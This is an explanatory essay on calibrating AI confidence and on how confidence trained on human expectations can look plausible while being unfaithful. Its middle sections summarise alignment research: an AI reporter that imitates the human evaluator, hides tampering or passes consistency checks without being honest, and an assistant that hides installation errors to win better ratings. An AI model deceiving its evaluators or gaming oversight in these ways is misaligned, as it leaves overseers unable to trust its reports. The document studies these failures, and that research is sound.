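# Training a model's confidence to match human expectations, and the risk of plausible but unfaithful uncertainty

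## Confidence, calibration, plausibility and faithfulness

Many machine-learning systems indicate how confident they are in their answers. An image classifier assigns a probability to each possible label. A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can write "I'm 80% sure" or "I think so, but I may be wrong". People use these signals to decide which answers to double-check, so developers have good reason to improve them. One approach is to train a system to be unsure where people are unsure, or where people expect it to be. Such training might make the system's confidence a better guide to its mistakes, or it might only make that confidence look sensible.

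Suppose developers train an animal photo classifier to report doubt on blurred photographs, since people find those hard. Someone testing it sees its confidence drop as a picture gets blurrier and concludes that the classifier works. But most of the classifier's mistakes happen because it relies on a fine surface texture that people do not notice. When a sharp photograph of a dog contains the texture that went with cats in training, the classifier outputs "cat" with high confidence. The texture is an error source, meaning a property of the input or the model that causes mistakes, whether or not people can see it.

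This classifier is made up, but the parts of the example are realistic. The survey *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) describes a similar cat detector, which people would assume relies on whiskers and a tail when it may rely on texture patterns. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2025) found that people and neural networks both became less certain on noisy images, but with standard methods the correlation between human and model uncertainty never rose above 0.35 (1 would be a perfect match, 0 none). In another test, *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) found that on 50.4% of the images, eight classifiers agreed unanimously while the human annotators did not. However, each image had about fifty annotators, and a single stray vote counted as disagreement.

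### Calibration and discrimination

The word "confidence" covers several signals. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, separate the probabilities a language model assigns to the pieces of text in its answer, the confidence it expresses in words or numbers, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. These signals can disagree within one model. Users mostly see only the text, so stated confidence matters most to them. This is the probability or hedge in the model's output that indicates how likely its answer is to be right.

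Stated confidence is calibrated when it agrees with accuracy. Among all answers with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ should be right:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

When a calibrated model reports 80% confidence on each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them should be right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so it can't be judged from a single one.

The usual measures are easiest to explain with a small example. A model answers ten questions. It reports 0.9 confidence on five of them and gets four right, then reports 0.6 confidence on the other five and gets two right.

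Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the $N$ answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For the ten answers this is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15, where zero would be best.

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

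$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A right answer given with 0.9 confidence scores 0.01, and a wrong one scores 0.81. The average over all ten answers is 0.225, and lower is better.

Discrimination is a different property: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence $c$. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting half:

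$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10. Counting each tie as half gives a score of (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip.

If the model instead reports 0.6 on all ten questions, its calibration is perfect because six of the ten answers are right, but the reports can't help anyone pick out the four that are wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use this kind of report in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* to show that calibration does not guarantee discrimination.

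| Reported confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 on five answers, 0.6 on five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

ECE ranks the useless report first. The Brier score does not, because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the reported probability is the true one. If an answer's true chance of being right is $q$, reporting $p$ costs on average

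$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is smallest at $p = q$. The score also splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty, as *EpiCaR* (2026) notes. For the varied reports the split is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24: a small penalty for miscalibration, a larger credit for telling safer answers from riskier ones, and a remainder that depends only on overall accuracy. The constant report earns no penalty and no credit.

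AUROC has the opposite limitation to ECE, since it depends only on how the confidences are ranked. Halving every confidence in the first row would leave the AUROC at 0.71, even though the confidences would then be far too low.

When a model's confidence only weakly separates its correct answers from its wrong ones, withholding low-confidence answers also removes many correct ones. For factual questions, Yona and colleagues found that published AUROC values cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To reduce its error rate to 5% this way, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

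### Plausibility and faithfulness

None of these measures assesses whether a report describes what goes on inside the model. Researchers who study explanations of AI systems have worked on that problem for longer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Much of the work on explanations now uses this distinction.

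An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. They give the example of a separate text generator that learns to explain a model's decisions by imitating explanations that people wrote. Its output will probably sound good, but nothing in its training ties that output to how the model decided. They also describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, with legal consequences. They write that a plausible but unfaithful interpretation "may be the worst-case scenario" here. An implausible one would have given the judge a reason to question it.

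Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to say whether an explanation matched its reasoning, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, people cannot write labels that would train a system to be faithful; they can only supply their own idea of a good reason. This seems right for explanations, but confidence is easier to assess because researchers can count a model's errors and resample its answers to see how much they vary, without asking anyone whether the model's stated confidence seems reasonable.

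Researchers usually test an explanation by changing the input. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the prompts of a forecasting model. In 23% of the cases where this shifted the forecast a lot, the written reasoning stayed the same, so it had left out evidence that mattered. However, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), existing criteria can give conflicting results on whether the same explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be strictly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness. Explanations can still be useful. In the experiments of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models' explanations of their own answers helped others, on average, predict what the models would do. About 7% of the explanations from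 frontier models were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor who relied on them got the answer wrong, compared with about 15% for two small models.

In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020, published in a journal in 2021), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that developers should not make plausibility a goal, even alongside faithfulness. They imagine a system with two parts, a selector that highlights words in a film review and a predictor that judges the review from those words alone. The review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting, and its writer is "disappointed" only that it is so short. The system wrongly classes the review as negative because of the word "Iran", and would class it as positive if the word were "Hawaii". But the selector learned to imitate human highlights, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason,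 so it highlights "disappointed" instead. The reader sees what looks like an innocent misreading of that word and doesn't learn of the system's prejudice.

Their general argument about incentives is that a system optimized for plausibility serves a goal its user did not ask for. People sometimes explain things to persuade, but someone using an AI system wants to understand its decision, whether or not it was correct. When the answer is wrong, they describe the difference between a faithful explanation and a merely plausible one as that between "an innocent mistake and an intentional lie". "Intentional" is a strong word for a selector that has only followed its training, but the argument holds without it, because training for plausibility rewards convincing explanations even when the answer is wrong.

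They don't think faithfulness is enough either. A selector could signal its verdict through the position of the highlight, for example by highlighting the start of the text for positive and the end for negative. The highlight would be a faithful account of what the predictor received, by the usual definition, but the reader would learn nothing from it. An explanation also has to work the way its readers assume it does. The same applies to a confidence report, since readers take "80%" to mean right four times in five.

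### Three questions about a confidence report

A confidence report makes a claim about the world (this answer is probably right) as well as one about the model, so plausibility and faithfulness do not cover everything one would want to check. There are three questions to ask:

- Does the report look right to people?
- Does it match the model's intrinsic uncertainty, that is, how much the model's answers vary in meaning when someone samples the same question repeatedly?
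- Does it match the model's actual error rate?

People may judge whether a model's reported confidence looks right by comparing it with human-perceived uncertainty, which is how unsure they are about the item themselves, or with human expectation, which is how likely they think the model is to be right. The two can differ. For example, few people can multiply two nine-digit numbers in their heads, but most would expect a computer to do it.

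Neither comparison reliably catches errors. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), participants saw answers from three language models with the models' explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Their estimates separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, reached 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence without making them better at spotting errors. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, but this is usual for people who ask a chatbot questions.

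For intrinsic uncertainty, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, propose a direct measure. Sample the question $k$ more times and count how many of the new answers $A_i$ contradict the original answer $A$:

$$\mathrm{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[A \text{ contradicts } A_i]$$

The answer's decisiveness, $\mathrm{dec}(A)$, is the probability a reader would give it from the wording alone. For a single claim, faithfulness is $1 - |\mathrm{dec}(A) - \mathrm{conf}(A)|$. If 8 of 20 new answers contradict the original, $\mathrm{conf}(A)$ is 0.6. A flat assertion has a decisiveness of 1 and so scores 0.6, while a hedge that readers take to mean 60% scores 1. A model whose answers rarely vary would score well by never hedging, so Yona and colleagues average the scores evenly across confidence levels.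 A model whose wording is unrelated to its consistency then scores 0.5. The measure is estimated from outputs rather than read from the model's internals, and it depends on what counts as a contradiction. "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" do not contradict each other, but a stricter test would treat them as different answers.

The three questions can have different answers for the same report. Imagine a model that takes its stated confidence from a table of its past accuracy by subject, which is 90% for geography and 50% for chemistry. Its reports are calibrated on new questions of the same kind, and they help users. They are also unfaithful, because the model reports 90% even on a geography question where its samples split evenly between two cities. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an equivalent case for explanations, in which a system highlights sensible words whenever its answer is right and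 random punctuation whenever it is wrong. The highlights would help people make better decisions, although they have nothing to do with how the system decides.

It is harder to detect a model that has learned to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, a kind of shortcut that Yona and colleagues warn about in their 2026 paper. The hedges look right, and because models do make more mistakes about obscure people, they may look reasonably calibrated too. Ordinary test questions would not expose the shortcut. The test would need rare names on which the model's answers are consistent, or famous ones on which they vary, just as a test of the animal classifier would need sharp photographs with a misleading texture.

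A model might be asked for the capital of Australia twenty times and wrongly answer "Sydney" with complete certainty each time. Its faithfulness score would be 1, the best possible, even though its Brier score would also be 1, the worst possible. Its stated confidence would also seem plausible to anyone who believes Sydney is the capital.

Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes", and they are not rare. According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), nearly half of the answers that a model repeats with the same meaning are wrong in some datasets. Lack of knowledge does not explain all of these errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had repeatedly answered correctly and added a harmless-looking preamble, such as a child's request for help with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and for 10% to 40% of those, the model's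 certainty was above the threshold that best separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

Faithfulness and calibration can call for opposite wording. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that has absorbed a falsehood from conspiracy forums and always gives the same answer. A calibrated hedge ("I think so, but I'm really not sure") would misreport the model's certainty. They prefer faithfulness, partly because a model in principle always has access to its own consistency, which some training methods already use as their target. Calibration with any useful detail requires the model to tell its true claims from its false ones, and where it cannot, every answer gets the same hedge. That is a fair argument about what training can achieve, but it does not settle what users need. Someone deciding whether to follow a drug dosage needs the error rate, since a faithful report of certainty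 about a wrong dose gives no warning. An engineer investigating why the model keeps giving that dose needs the faithful report, because a calibrated hedge would hide that the answer never changes.

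## What a model learns when human expectations are the target

Developers can train a model's confidence to match correctness, human expectations or a mixture of the two. A short calculation shows what a model trained on the mixture will report.

### The cost of mixing in expectations

For an input $x$, let $a(x)$ be the model's true chance of being right, $h(x)$ the human expectation and $c(x)$ the confidence the model reports. With $y$ for the outcome, as in the Brier score, training minimizes a weighted sum of two squared errors:

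$$(1-\lambda)(c-y)^2 + \lambda(c-h)^2$$

The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0 (correctness only) to 1 (expectation only). Since $y$ is 1 with probability $a$, the average loss on inputs like $x$ is

$$(1-\lambda)\left[(c-a)^2 + a(1-a)\right] + \lambda(c-h)^2$$

The term $a(1-a)$ does not depend on $c$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(1-\lambda)(c-a) + \lambda(c-h) = 0$, and therefore

$$c = (1-\lambda)a + \lambda h$$

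If a model gets 60% of some kind of question right and people expect 90%, training with equal weights leads it to report 75%.

The reported confidence misses the true chance by $\lambda(h-a)$. The Brier score is best at $c = a$, so the excess is the average squared miss:

$$\mathrm{BS}(c) - \mathrm{BS}(a) = \lambda^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[(a-h)^2\right]$$

Because $\lambda$ is squared, the penalty for a weight of 0.1 is only 1% of the penalty for a weight of 1. The derivation assumes that the model is flexible enough, and has enough data, to learn both $a$ and $h$. Log loss, the other common choice, leads to the same mixture, but the penalty has a different formula.

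There is no cost if people's expectations are accurate. Somewhat inaccurate expectations can even help when developers have few graded answers. Suppose they estimate $a$ from $n$ graded answers of one kind. The share of right answers varies by chance around $a$, with variance $v = a(1-a)/n$, so the expected squared error of the mixture is

$$(1-\lambda)^2 v + \lambda^2(a-h)^2$$

which is smallest at $\lambda = v / \left(v + (a-h)^2\right)$. If the model is right 60% of the time and people expect 70%, the best weight on their expectation is one half with 24 graded answers and about 1% with 2,400. Developers don't know $a$ in advance, but they can pick $\lambda$ by comparing Brier scores on answers they kept out of training.

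How far $h$ is from $a$ in practice is an empirical question. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people revise their expectations. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the estimate did not change. When it did, the changes followed patterns that a small language model could learn from the text of the questions, so a model trained on human expectations could presumably learn them too.

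These patterns can mislead people. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who has seen it solve multivariable problems might well trust it with single-variable ones. In their data, people became overconfident about the largest models after short interactions, which worsened those models' results when mistakes had serious consequences. The algebra above also applies when the target is people's own uncertainty about an item, which correlates only weakly with neural networks' uncertainty.

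### A calibrated classifier that misses on every image type

For example, suppose the animal classifier's photographs are either clear or blurred, and the animal's fur has either an ordinary texture or an odd, misleading one, with all four combinations equally common. People still notice only the blur, but they know the classifier's record on clear and blurred photographs, so their expectations are as accurate as blur alone allows.

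| Image type | True accuracy | Human expectation | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear, ordinary texture | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.18 |
| Clear, odd texture | 0.62 | 0.80 | +0.18 |
| Blurred, ordinary texture | 0.78 | 0.60 | −0.18 |
| Blurred, odd texture | 0.42 | 0.60 | +0.18 |

Developers now train the classifier's confidence on human expectation alone, so it reports 80% on clear images and 60% on blurred ones. It is perfectly calibrated, since it gets 80% of the clear images right and 60% of the blurred ones. Yet its confidence differs from its true accuracy by 0.18 on every type. Its Brier score is 0.200, against 0.1676 for a classifier that reports its true accuracy on each type. The difference of 0.0324 is the square of that 0.18 error.

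The classifier reports 80% confidence on every clear image, so its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones within that group. Its AUROC there is 0.5, whereas reporting the true accuracy for each type of image would give 0.78. Images with odd textures account for 95% of the mistakes on clear images. The classifier is also more confident on clear images with odd textures, where it is right 62% of the time, than on blurred images with ordinary textures, where it is right 78% of the time. Double-checking every image with a reported confidence of 60% would catch two thirds of all mistakes, while the same number of checks on odd-textured images would catch 80%.

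Mixing the targets gives a result that I would not have guessed from the calibration figures alone.

| Weight on expectation ($\lambda$) | Confidence on the four types, in the order above | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.98, 0.62, 0.78, 0.42 | 0 | 0.1676 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.89, 0.71, 0.69, 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.1757 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.60, 0.60 | 0 | 0.2000 | 0.62 |

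With equal weights, the classifier has a better Brier score and AUROC than with expectation alone, but a worse ECE. A developer who chose $\lambda$ by ECE could therefore drop correctness from the target entirely. The classifier in the last row still makes errors, but they cancel out in the ECE because it gives the same confidence to types on which it is overconfident and types on which it is underconfident.

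Whether the errors cancel depends on the mix of images. Suppose users in another country photograph breeds with unusual coats, and odd textures rise from 50% to 90% of images. The classifier's accuracy falls to 65.6% on clear images and 45.6% on blurred ones, while its reported confidence stays at 80% and 60%. It is then overconfident by 14.4 percentage points on both. A classifier that reported its true accuracy on each type of image would be calibrated for any mix.

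### Checking calibration by error source

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study this kind of hidden error, which statisticians call grouping loss. Write $\bar a_c$ for the average accuracy of all answers that share the confidence $c$. The Brier score then splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(c-\bar a_c)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar a_c-a)^2\right]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[a(1-a)\right]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

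For the classifier trained on expectation alone, these are 0, 0.0324 and 0.1676. Grouping loss is the variance of the true accuracy among answers with the same confidence, and ordinary calibration measures do not detect it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give a medical example in which a calibrated classifier assigns a 60% risk of cancer to a group of patients. The group could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do.

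Testers can't observe the true accuracy on a single input, but they can divide the answers at each confidence level into groups and compare the groups' average accuracy. The variance between these averages is a lower bound on the grouping loss. For the animal classifier, dividing the images by texture gives the full grouping loss of 0.0324, while dividing them by blur gives a bound of zero because all the images at a given confidence are equally clear.

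So testers have to check calibration separately for each source of error, and the properties that people notice first may be the wrong ones to check. Checking a suspected source doesn't take much data. With 100 clear images of each texture, the standard error of each accuracy would be at most about 5 points, small enough to reveal a gap of 18 points. Finding an unsuspected source is harder, because a search through many groups will turn up some that look miscalibrated by chance. Testers would need to confirm each finding on fresh data.

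An algorithm can search for groups of answers with similar over- or underconfidence. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) did this with a decision tree and found substantial grouping loss in language models, both in the tree's groups and in groups the researchers defined by popularity. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also found it in pre-trained image and text networks, especially when the test data differed from the training data. A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires calibration within every subgroup that an algorithm can efficiently identify. Even multicalibration does not guarantee the right confidence for each individual input, and such a guarantee is impossible in general.

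### When people supply the labels

The developers of the animal classifier can avoid the problem by training on correctness, because they know which animal is in each photograph. For harder questions, the only label may be a person's judgement of whether the answer is right. The $y$ in the loss is then that judgement, and even with $\lambda = 0$ the trained confidence approaches the chance that a person would mark the answer as right.

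*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the general problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, uses camera footage and a planned sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People approve plans whose predicted footage looks good. But under some plans, a thief might take the diamond and make the camera show a fake picture of it. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering internally, even though the footage shows no sign of it.

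The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?". They train it on simple cases in which people can tell what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal representation of the diamond into an answer. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer. Both do well on simple cases, but only the direct translator reports tampering that people can't see.

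If the human labels contain mistakes, the human simulator fits them better because it reproduces the mistakes. Otherwise, the two reporters fit equally well, and training on the labels doesn't favor either one. The same ambiguity applies to a confidence report trained on human judgement, which could draw on whatever inside the model predicts errors or on cues that would make a person doubtful.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove versions of both claims. In their example, a system labels code as correct or faulty, and an engineer grades the labels. If the engineer grades every training example correctly but would miss subtle bugs in later code, a system that predicts whether code works gets the same marks in training as one that predicts the engineer's verdict. Their theorem states that a training method may produce the system that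 imitates the evaluator if the method depends only on behaviour and does not favour one fully capable system over another. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that the system can learn, every fully capable system imitates the evaluator.

A "fully capable" model here must earn the best possible marks under any change in the environment. Real training stops well short of that, and neural networks tend to learn simpler patterns first. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of the weaker model's mistakes, though not all. The theorem for perfect training labels also shows only what may happen, not how likely it is. It still means that good behaviour on questions people can grade doesn't prove honesty on questions they can't.

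Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it is the most probable one under the system's own model of the world, and truthful if it matches the world. For a system with enough knowledge and ability, the honest answer is also the truthful one, so rewarding truthful answers can encourage honesty. Their definition of honesty covers single best guesses but not reported probabilities, so a system could meet it and still misstate how sure it is.

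### Proposed remedies and objections to them

Christiano and colleagues test remedies with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a plausible case where it could produce the human simulator. One such case defeats the proposal, however rarely it would come up. Their objections therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but it might still work most of the time.

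Some remedies look for training questions that a human simulator would get wrong. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool a human observer, and then supply the correct labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could find, and the operator exploits one that the observer doesn't think of. Training would penalize a reporter that imitated the observer. But it could instead produce a reporter that imitates a more careful person who checks for all hundred flaws. That reporter would match every label and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

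AI assistants could teach people that physics, but training a network that both predicts well and can explain to people what it has learned may take far more resources than training one that only predicts well. A more speculative remedy is for people to adopt whichever model of the world best predicts the footage. That model might have no part that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and then people could not use it to label anything beyond the footage itself.

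Other remedies keep the same labels and add a penalty to the training loss that should favour the direct translator:

- A penalty on complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary may grow with the size of the predictor, and for a large enough predictor the simulator could be simpler.
- A penalty on computation time. This meets a similar objection, but the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues think that a carefully chosen dataset might give it a lasting advantage.
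- A penalty on using late steps of the predictor's computation. The simulator needs the predicted footage, which comes last. However, a robber might rig the camera first and steal the diamond only if nobody will notice. What people will believe is then settled before the theft is, and a reporter can save time by answering "safe" at that point.
- A penalty on working with many different predictors. The translator depends on the details of one predictor, while the simulator needs only its footage. A bad reporter could get around this by checking for the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other.

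Christiano and colleagues also consider checking whether a reporter is consistent across inputs. If two scenes are nearly identical, but tampering is obvious in one and hidden in the other, a reporter that mentions the tampering only in the obvious case looks suspicious. They argue that a reporter could learn to pass such checks without being honest, but admit that their argument is far from conclusive. A similar check would work well on the animal classifier. Testers could change only the texture in a photograph, then see whether confidence changes along with accuracy.

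When the report came out, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. Friedl and colleagues still treat the problem as open in 2026 and offer no solution.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Another approach tries to correct for mistakes in people's judgements. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A user who takes the absence of errors as a good sign will rate a hidden failure above a visible one, so training on these ratings rewards hiding failures. If the developers knew what the user believed had happened, they could count the rating as approval of a successful installation.

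Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, generalize this idea. They describe each piece of behaviour by the strength of the features an evaluator cares about. Let $t$ be the list of true strengths, $b$ the strengths the evaluator believes are present, and $r$ the value the evaluator places on each feature. Then

$$\text{rating} = b \cdot r \qquad\qquad \text{true value} = t \cdot r$$

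Developers who know $b$ for each rated item can try to solve for $r$, and then apply it to the true features $t$.

One of their examples concerns computer code, with validity and security vulnerabilities among its features. Suppose an evaluator values validity at 2 and a vulnerability at −5, but misses the vulnerability in a valid piece of code and rates it 2. If the evaluator never notices a vulnerability in any of the code, the ratings contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and a value of +5 would fit them just as well. But if the evaluator spots a vulnerability in another valid piece of code and rates it −3, the difference between the two ratings shows that a vulnerability is worth −5. The true value of the first piece is therefore also −3, and this can be worked out even if the evaluator never finds its vulnerability.

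Roughly speaking, evaluators must at least sometimes notice each feature that matters. The people who judge the animal classifier never notice texture, so their expectation of 80% on clear images is as consistent with true accuracies of 80% and 80% as with 98% and 62%. Even a perfect account of what they can see would not show which pair is correct. Correctness labels would, and the expectations of people who sometimes notice the unusual texture might.

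Developers can't list everything an evaluator believes, so Lang and Forré suggest using a large pre-trained model. Its activations would stand in for the true features, and an adapted version of the model would stand in for the evaluator's beliefs. The adapted version could be the same model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable copy. Developers would fit a linear function from the adapted version's activations to the human ratings, then apply that function to the original model's activations.

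Lang and Forré call the adaptation the most speculative part of the proposal. A model given such a prompt might write what a person would write while its activations still distinguish true statements from false ones. The fitted function would then be based on the wrong beliefs. The theory also assumes that the values of the features add up to the total. Lang and Forré have not tested the proposal in experiments.

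Harris and colleagues tested a simpler, related idea. They tell the model during training how reliable its evaluator is, and at deployment they tell it that the evaluator is ideal. In one experiment, a small language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The reward for agreeing with wrong answers varied, and a label in each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. When given a label for a strict evaluator, which it had not seen in training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. Randomly shuffled labels gave no improvement. But results varied a lot between training runs. The model learned to use the label in six of nine runs and kept agreeing with users in the other three.

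The other experiment trained a model on politically slanted articles. Labels telling the model about the slant raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8% to 64.8%. The original model scored 82.0% before training on those articles, so the labels recovered a little under half of the drop caused by the slanted training. Both experiments used small models and simple tasks, and neither involved stated confidence.

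## Human disagreement and human confidence as training labels

An image dataset usually gives each picture one correct label. If that label is "cat", the training target is 100% cat and 0% everything else, even if a third of the people who look at the picture would call it a dog. A soft label is instead a distribution over the possible answers, usually based on many people's choices. Soft labels are the most direct way to train a model to be unsure where people are unsure.

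### From votes to target probabilities

Suppose 50 people label a small, blurry photograph. 35 choose "cat" and 15 choose "dog", so the soft label is 0.7 for cat, 0.3 for dog and zero for everything else. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between this human distribution $p_{\text{hum}}$ and the classifier's prediction $p_\theta$, summed over the possible labels $k$:

$$L = -\sum_k p_{\text{hum}}(k \mid x)\,\log p_\theta(k \mid x)$$

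A classifier that predicts 0.99 for cat and 0.01 for dog has a loss of 1.39. Predicting 0.7 and 0.3 lowers the loss to 0.61, the minimum for this image. With the ordinary label "cat", the confident prediction would have the lower loss, 0.01 compared with 0.36.

The classifier turns a raw score for each label into a probability, and the derivative of the loss with respect to that score is $p_\theta(k \mid x) - p_{\text{hum}}(k \mid x)$. Training therefore raises the score for "dog" when its predicted probability is below 0.3 and lowers it when the probability is above 0.3.

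Votes record disagreement between people, but not how unsure each person is. If 50 people were each 70% sure of "cat" and gave their best guess, the soft label would be 100% cat. Some researchers therefore ask people for their confidence. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), annotators of digit images recorded how unsure they were between classes. Models trained on these labels matched human uncertainty better than models trained on single labels, and much better than models trained on computer-generated soft labels.

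### What soft labels improved on CIFAR-10H

Much of the research on soft labels uses CIFAR-10H, a dataset that Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. It contains 511,400 judgements by online workers of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, about 51 per image. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. The low resolution made disagreement more likely, since people rarely disagree about sharp pictures of everyday objects. Even so, about 30% of the images account for most of the disagreement.

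Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of neural network on either the human distributions or the standard labels, then tested them on images increasingly different from the training set. On other CIFAR-10 images, human labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On the most distant test set, where, for example, a zebra counted as a horse, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Log loss (cross-entropy against the true label) fell from 0.7 to 0.5 on the CIFAR-10 images and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the most distant set.

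Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so these are real improvements in the predicted probabilities. The networks trained on human labels were also far less confident when they were wrong, and only slightly less confident when they were right. This is some of the best evidence that human labels can help confidence track errors. But average confidence on right and wrong answers doesn't determine either calibration error or AUROC, and Peterson and colleagues reported neither.

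They also tested adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the pixels calculated to make a network fail. After a one-step attack, networks fine-tuned on human labels had roughly half the log loss of those fine-tuned on standard labels, and accuracy was higher for five of the eight types. A stronger attack that repeats the step many times reduced accuracy to 1% with human labels and 0% with standard labels.

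Any method that makes a network less overconfident might bring similar benefits. To check this, Peterson and colleagues took networks already trained on standard labels and fine-tuned them in several ways. One alternative was mixup, which blends pairs of images and blends their labels in the same proportions, without any human judgements of ambiguity. Another gave every image in a class the average human distribution for that class. The results for one network, DenseNet, show the trade-off (lower is better):

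| Labels used for fine-tuning | Cross-entropy with human labels | Log loss, held-out images | Log loss, newly collected images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Mixup | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Human, averaged by class | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Human, image by image | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

Image-by-image human labels gave the closest match to people. But on held-out images from the same collection, log loss was slightly worse with human labels than with standard labels, as it was for most of the other networks. The network could often correctly identify these images even when people disagreed about them, so copying people's doubt made it underconfident. On newly collected images, where the network was less reliable, human labels helped. Mixup, which doesn't use human doubt, achieved 0.08 of the 0.11 improvement for DenseNet, but did slightly worse than standard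 labels for two other networks.

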